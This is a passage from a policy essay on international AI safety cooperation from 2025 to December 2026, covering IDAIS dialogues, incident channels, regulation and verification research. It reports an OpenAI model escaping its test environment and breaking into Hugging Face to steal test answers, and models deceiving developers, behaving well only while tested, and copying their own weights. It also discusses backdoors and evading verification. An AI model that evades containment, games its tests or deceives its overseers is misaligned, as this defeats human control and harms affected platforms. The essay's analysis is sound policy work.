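Anomaly also warns against stretching the idea of a public good to outcomes that people don't agree are good. People readily agree that averting a global catastrophe is good, but they may not agree about "AI safety" in a broader sense. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, required safety evaluations, but Singer and colleagues note that these focused mainly on politically sensitive content. The Venice signatories largely avoid this disagreement by concentrating on catastrophic risks.

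Blomquist and colleagues also worry that if safety becomes everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build frontier AI will feel less accountable for it. They add that companies may invest less in safety research if others expect them to give away the results, and that poorer countries may see safety rules as an obstacle to their development, as many did with limits on emissions. These are good reasons to say who must pay and who must act, which the Venice statement does only in part, but they aren't reasons to deny that safety is a public good.

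### Can rivals keep safety work separate?

Blomquist and colleagues doubt that states can separate safety work from the competition over capabilities as cleanly as the signatories want. They describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which safety work also makes AI more capable or needs capable AI. For example, better methods for understanding a model's internal workings could help people both supervise it and build a more powerful one. Incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content are easier to separate from capabilities.

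Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined cooperation between rivals one area at a time. Two of them worked at SAIF and Bengio was another co-author, so the paper is not an independent test of the Venice proposals. They used their own judgement to rate four kinds of cooperation for four risks: advancing AI everywhere, helping a rival in particular, exposing other sensitive information, and giving a rival a chance to do harm.

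| Area of cooperation | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols and standards | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Model evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

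Bucknall and colleagues take seriously the main objection to cooperation, which is that it leaks useful knowledge. Evaluators try to get the best possible performance from a model, and their techniques can also improve it. Telling a language model to "think step by step" helps evaluators find out what it can do, but it also raises the model's scores on many tasks, and developers have built the instruction into some reasoning models. Tests for biological or cyber weapons can require secret expertise. An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips may learn how its security works. A rival could also hide a backdoor in a jointly built verification tool and use it to fake compliance.

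They reply that states can choose what to share. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Inspectors of AI could likewise check a few agreed facts, such as how much computing power a training run used. Developers of verification tools could publish the code and pay people to find backdoors.

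This reply is persuasive for verification research, which the Venice funds would support, and for common standards on incidents and safety frameworks. It is less persuasive for dangerous-capability tests, which are among the hardest things for rivals to share. The Venice safety framework depends on these tests to show when a model has passed an early-warning threshold. States could agree on the threshold and each run their own tests in secret, but they would then need a way to trust each other's results. Bucknall and colleagues point to early prototypes of secure testing environments that keep test data private, which might eventually make this possible.

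American politics makes even the safer kinds of cooperation difficult. By June 2025, according to Singer and colleagues, members of Congress had proposed restricting joint AI research with China, and the US government had put BAAI, the host of the Beijing dialogue, on a trade blacklist.

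## What later dialogues and governments did, 2025 to December 2026

IDAIS met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026. At both meetings the scientists focused on dangers they now considered present or very close, and asked for a narrower set of measures than they had in Venice. Governments did a good deal about AI safety in the same period, but mostly within their own borders.

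### Shanghai and London

The Shanghai dialogue ran from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. It focused on AI deception. The signatories wrote that some AI systems already had "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) contrasts this with earlier IDAIS statements, which had mostly placed such risks in the future. Concordia's chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, so the comparison is not independent, but the change in wording is clear.

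The organisers' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists three demands. Developers should test their models rigorously and monitor them before and after release. Countries should agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Researchers should work out how to build systems that are safe by design, instead of adding protections afterwards.

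The word "verifiable" addresses a weakness of the Beijing red lines, which came without tests. But deception makes verification harder, because a model may behave well only while it is being tested.

In September 2025 a wider campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments for an international agreement on red lines. The Jakarta Post (2025) gives its deadline as the end of 2026. Governments had not reached an agreement by early December 2026. Even sympathetic experts found the details hard to settle. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which records discussions in Athens, sets out possible red lines that "do not represent full consensus among participants".

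The London dialogue, held at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, dealt with the misuse of AI. Its signatories predicted that non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. They said that "leading AI jurisdictions", above all the United States and China, had a particular responsibility for coordination. The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

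| Venice idea | Shanghai, 2025 | London, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International body of safety authorities | Kept, to coordinate standards and verification | Dropped in favour of arrangements for sharing information about threats |
| Emergency plans | Not among the three demands | Narrowed to defending infrastructure and responding to biological attacks |
| Safety cases | Replaced by a general demand for testing and monitoring | Replaced by testing and possible delay above capability thresholds |
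| Checks on other states' claims | Kept, for red lines | Dropped |
| Global research funds | Narrowed to investment in safe-by-design research | Replaced by government funding for safeguards and defences |

The London statement went further than the Venice statement in one respect, calling for governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber capability together and write the resulting tests and delays into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The signatories don't explain whether they mean a treaty or separate agreements within each country. Separate agreements would be much easier to reach, but they wouldn't stop a company elsewhere from releasing an equally dangerous model.

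The London statement also covered open-weight models, which the Venice statement had left out. The signatories considered delays especially important for these models because nobody can recall them after release. They also wanted developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, although they expected this only to slow the spread of that knowledge.

The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. This is probably a translation error, but it is awkward because the warning is addressed mainly to the US and Chinese governments.

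### Emergency preparedness

The London signatories put attacks by criminals and terrorists first and mentioned loss of control as a later risk. A few months afterwards, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to Fortune (2026), it was trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test it was taking. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Other companies then disclosed similar incidents.

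Under the Venice proposal, OpenAI would have reported the escape to a national authority, which could have warned its counterparts abroad. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for something similar. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) describes a body that would set standards for containing models during tests, keep a registry of serious incidents, and eventually make the registry public. The signatories also wanted developers to isolate advanced models from outside networks at first.

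Hinton and Bengio signed both this letter and the Venice statement, but the letter had a more immediate cause. In *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Riehl, 2026), David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who signed the letter, said the drafters were responding to models breaking containment. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks. A registry would be useful even if he is right, since engineers in other industries learn from ordinary failures too.

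Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested a "technology stability board" that would regulate testing and release and handle incident reports, but the board is still only an idea.

In late September 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, the White House announced (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

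Of all government measures, this channel comes closest to answering Hadfield's question about whom to call. But a tripwire needs an agreed trigger and response, and neither is public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that officials had not said who would staff the channel. The channel is a political commitment between two governments, with no known penalty if either stays silent, and there is no evidence that the Venice statement inspired it.

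Expert opinion on the dialogue is cautious. A Brookings analysis recommends regular exchanges between technical specialists, leaving red lines and limits on releases until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, notes that Washington has restricted Chinese technology and that China has not published an agenda for the talks. It also says Alibaba banned internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese state database classed a flaw in it as a planted backdoor. It cites reports that an open Chinese model from Zhipu helped contain the OpenAI agent that had entered Hugging Face. If those reports are correct, the two countries' AI sectors cooperated by accident before their governments had organised any technical cooperation.

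Chinese President Xi Jinping also called for wider preparations at the World AI Conference in July 2026, proposing early-warning and emergency-response systems. The first of the four points in his speech was open innovation, including encouragement for open-source AI (People's Daily, 2026). The two aims conflict when an open model turns out to be dangerous. The speech does not bind other countries, and it does not show that the Venice statement influenced it, since officials commonly speak of early warning for other hazards.

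The international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, has remained a technical forum, though it could have become the body that the Venice statement proposed. Its members have tested models together, but they cannot require a state to register models or act on an alert. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes this more modest role. The network still includes the United States but not China.

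Even cooperation between its members is fragile. According to Reuters, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, and lifted the block only on 11 October 2026. If close allies can lose access, a similar arrangement between rivals would need firmer guarantees.

### Safety assurance

AI developers have more formal duties than they did in September 2024, but no single set of rules covers the leading companies in both the United States and China.

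| Measure | Legal force | What developers do | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models, and report serious incidents | American and Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Voluntary way of complying with the Act | Explain to regulators why a model's risks are acceptable | Several American companies; no Chinese company among the first signatories |
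| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Binding | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Mainly American companies |
| China's safety commitments, July 2025 | Voluntary | Maintain safety teams, test models and disclose some practices | 22 Chinese companies |
| US federal framework, June 2026 | Voluntary on paper | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | American companies |
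| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary, with no formal enforcement | Follow agreed safety measures | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia |

The European code comes closest to the safety case that the Venice statement called for. A developer that signs it must set its own criteria for acceptable risk and then justify a model's release in a report to the EU's AI Office. In many cases, it must also bring in independent evaluators. But it doesn't need the office's approval before release. The code gives developers five days to report a serious security breach, including one in which a model copies its own weights out of their control. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company under the AI Act up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

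Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the Act was enough to address the risks from rogue AI systems. That is a strong claim, because the rules depend heavily on developers noticing their own incidents, and OpenAI took days to connect the Hugging Face intrusion with its own model.

SB 53 puts more weight on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The developers must also report critical incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade its controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, which is similar to the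 fifth Beijing red line. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions in revenue.

Two signatories of the Venice statement contributed to these rules. Bengio chaired one of the working groups that drafted the European code, and Cuéllar co-led the expert report on frontier AI that California's legislators drew on for SB 53. But both had long worked on AI policy, and the AI Act was already law when they met in Venice. No source credits the statement with either measure.

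The American federal government has intervened more readily than its voluntary framework suggests. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

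These episodes show that a state can stop a frontier model quickly, which was far from obvious in 2024. They also show why the Venice signatories wanted thresholds fixed beforehand. If the passing mark is secret, developers can't prepare for the test, and foreign governments can't tell whether a decision was about safety or trade. Officials were still withholding details of how the testing framework worked in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

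Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which is stricter than the Venice framework, where expert approval was optional. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some harms to third parties. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three had become law by 4 December 2026, and they would not bind China.

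In China, Concordia AI found the companies' published safety practices "relatively generic". A framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia is more detailed, with red lines and early-warning indicators for risks such as cyberattacks, deception and self-replication. A companion report applies them to 18 models. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed yellow warning lines and red lines in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting. The framework's resemblance to the Venice statement therefore does not by itself show that the statement influenced it, although two researchers from the laboratory had signed in Venice.

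### Verification and its funding

Researchers have made progress on checking AI models, though mostly at a small scale. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that lets a developer and an auditor test a model without trusting each other. The test runs inside a sealed part of a computer, which keeps the model's weights and the auditor's questions private and then signs a record of what ran. They tried it on Llama 3.1, an openly available model. The prototype is a working example of what the Venice statement's verification proposal needs, although both sides must still trust the hardware's manufacturer.

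Inspectors also need a way to check that a company is running the model it declared. An inspector can regenerate a sample of the company's answers on a trusted copy of the model, but tiny numerical differences between computers can change the output even when the model is the same. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that allows for these differences. In experiments, the test almost perfectly detected a compressed version of a model within 300 tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. It would not reveal a second model running in an undeclared data centre.

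Neither method has yet let one state check another's frontier training run, which would be difficult politically as well as technically. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American chipmaker Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip designed for the Chinese market, after US lawmakers had proposed location tracking for exported chips. If Chinese officials suspect that American chips are spying on them, they are unlikely to trust the same chips to monitor training runs impartially. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a Tsinghua commentary by Dong, proposes that scientists in both countries and elsewhere work together to design checks that reveal neither model weights nor trade secrets.

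Industry interest has grown since the Hugging Face incident. A public letter in July 2026 called for tools built with international coordination, and Fortune reported that AI laboratories wanted government-backed guidance that could be used to verify a slowdown.

Britain's Alignment Project is the closest equivalent to the research fund that the Venice statement called for. The AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million, and by February 2026 it had £27 million from governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. It supports research into keeping AI systems under control, and verification between states is at most a small part of its work. China does not contribute, and the corporate funding raises a question about independence that the Venice statement left open.

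£27 million is also far below "a significant fraction" of global AI research spending. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) projects that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the yearly output of a top-30 national economy, which implies hundreds of billions of dollars. £27 million is less than 0.05% of even $100 billion. The investment figure includes data centres as well as research, and other public programmes exist, but adjusting for either would still leave a very large gap. The Singapore document sets research priorities with participants from several countries, including China, but does not commit anyone to fund them.

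### Competing forums

Governments now have several forums for discussing AI, but they disagree about what the forums are for. In July 2026 the UN brought its 193 member states together in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, informed by a report from a new scientific panel. The United States and China are both members, but the dialogue does not bind them. Brookings (2026) links that summer's meetings with a widening divide between the two countries.

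China had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation a year earlier, with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Concordia AI lists the organisation's aims as cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI and coordinated governance. Premier Li Qiang, who announced it, also described AI as an international public good. This claim is broader than the claim that AI safety is a public good, and an organisation built around it could do much for poorer countries without asking developers for safety cases. China's accompanying action plan did propose emergency response, sharing information about threats and mutual recognition of safety tests. However, the conference issued the plan, and no public body was clearly responsible for carrying it out.

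Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. New American restrictions on AI chips took effect on the day of the meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counts them among the threats to better relations.

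Britain hopes to use the G20, to which both the United States and China belong. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), in which Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The first three overlap with the Venice proposals, but the announcement does not cite those proposals. Neither the United States nor China has agreed to the compact. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so a deadlock in the G20 could also delay binding rules in Britain.
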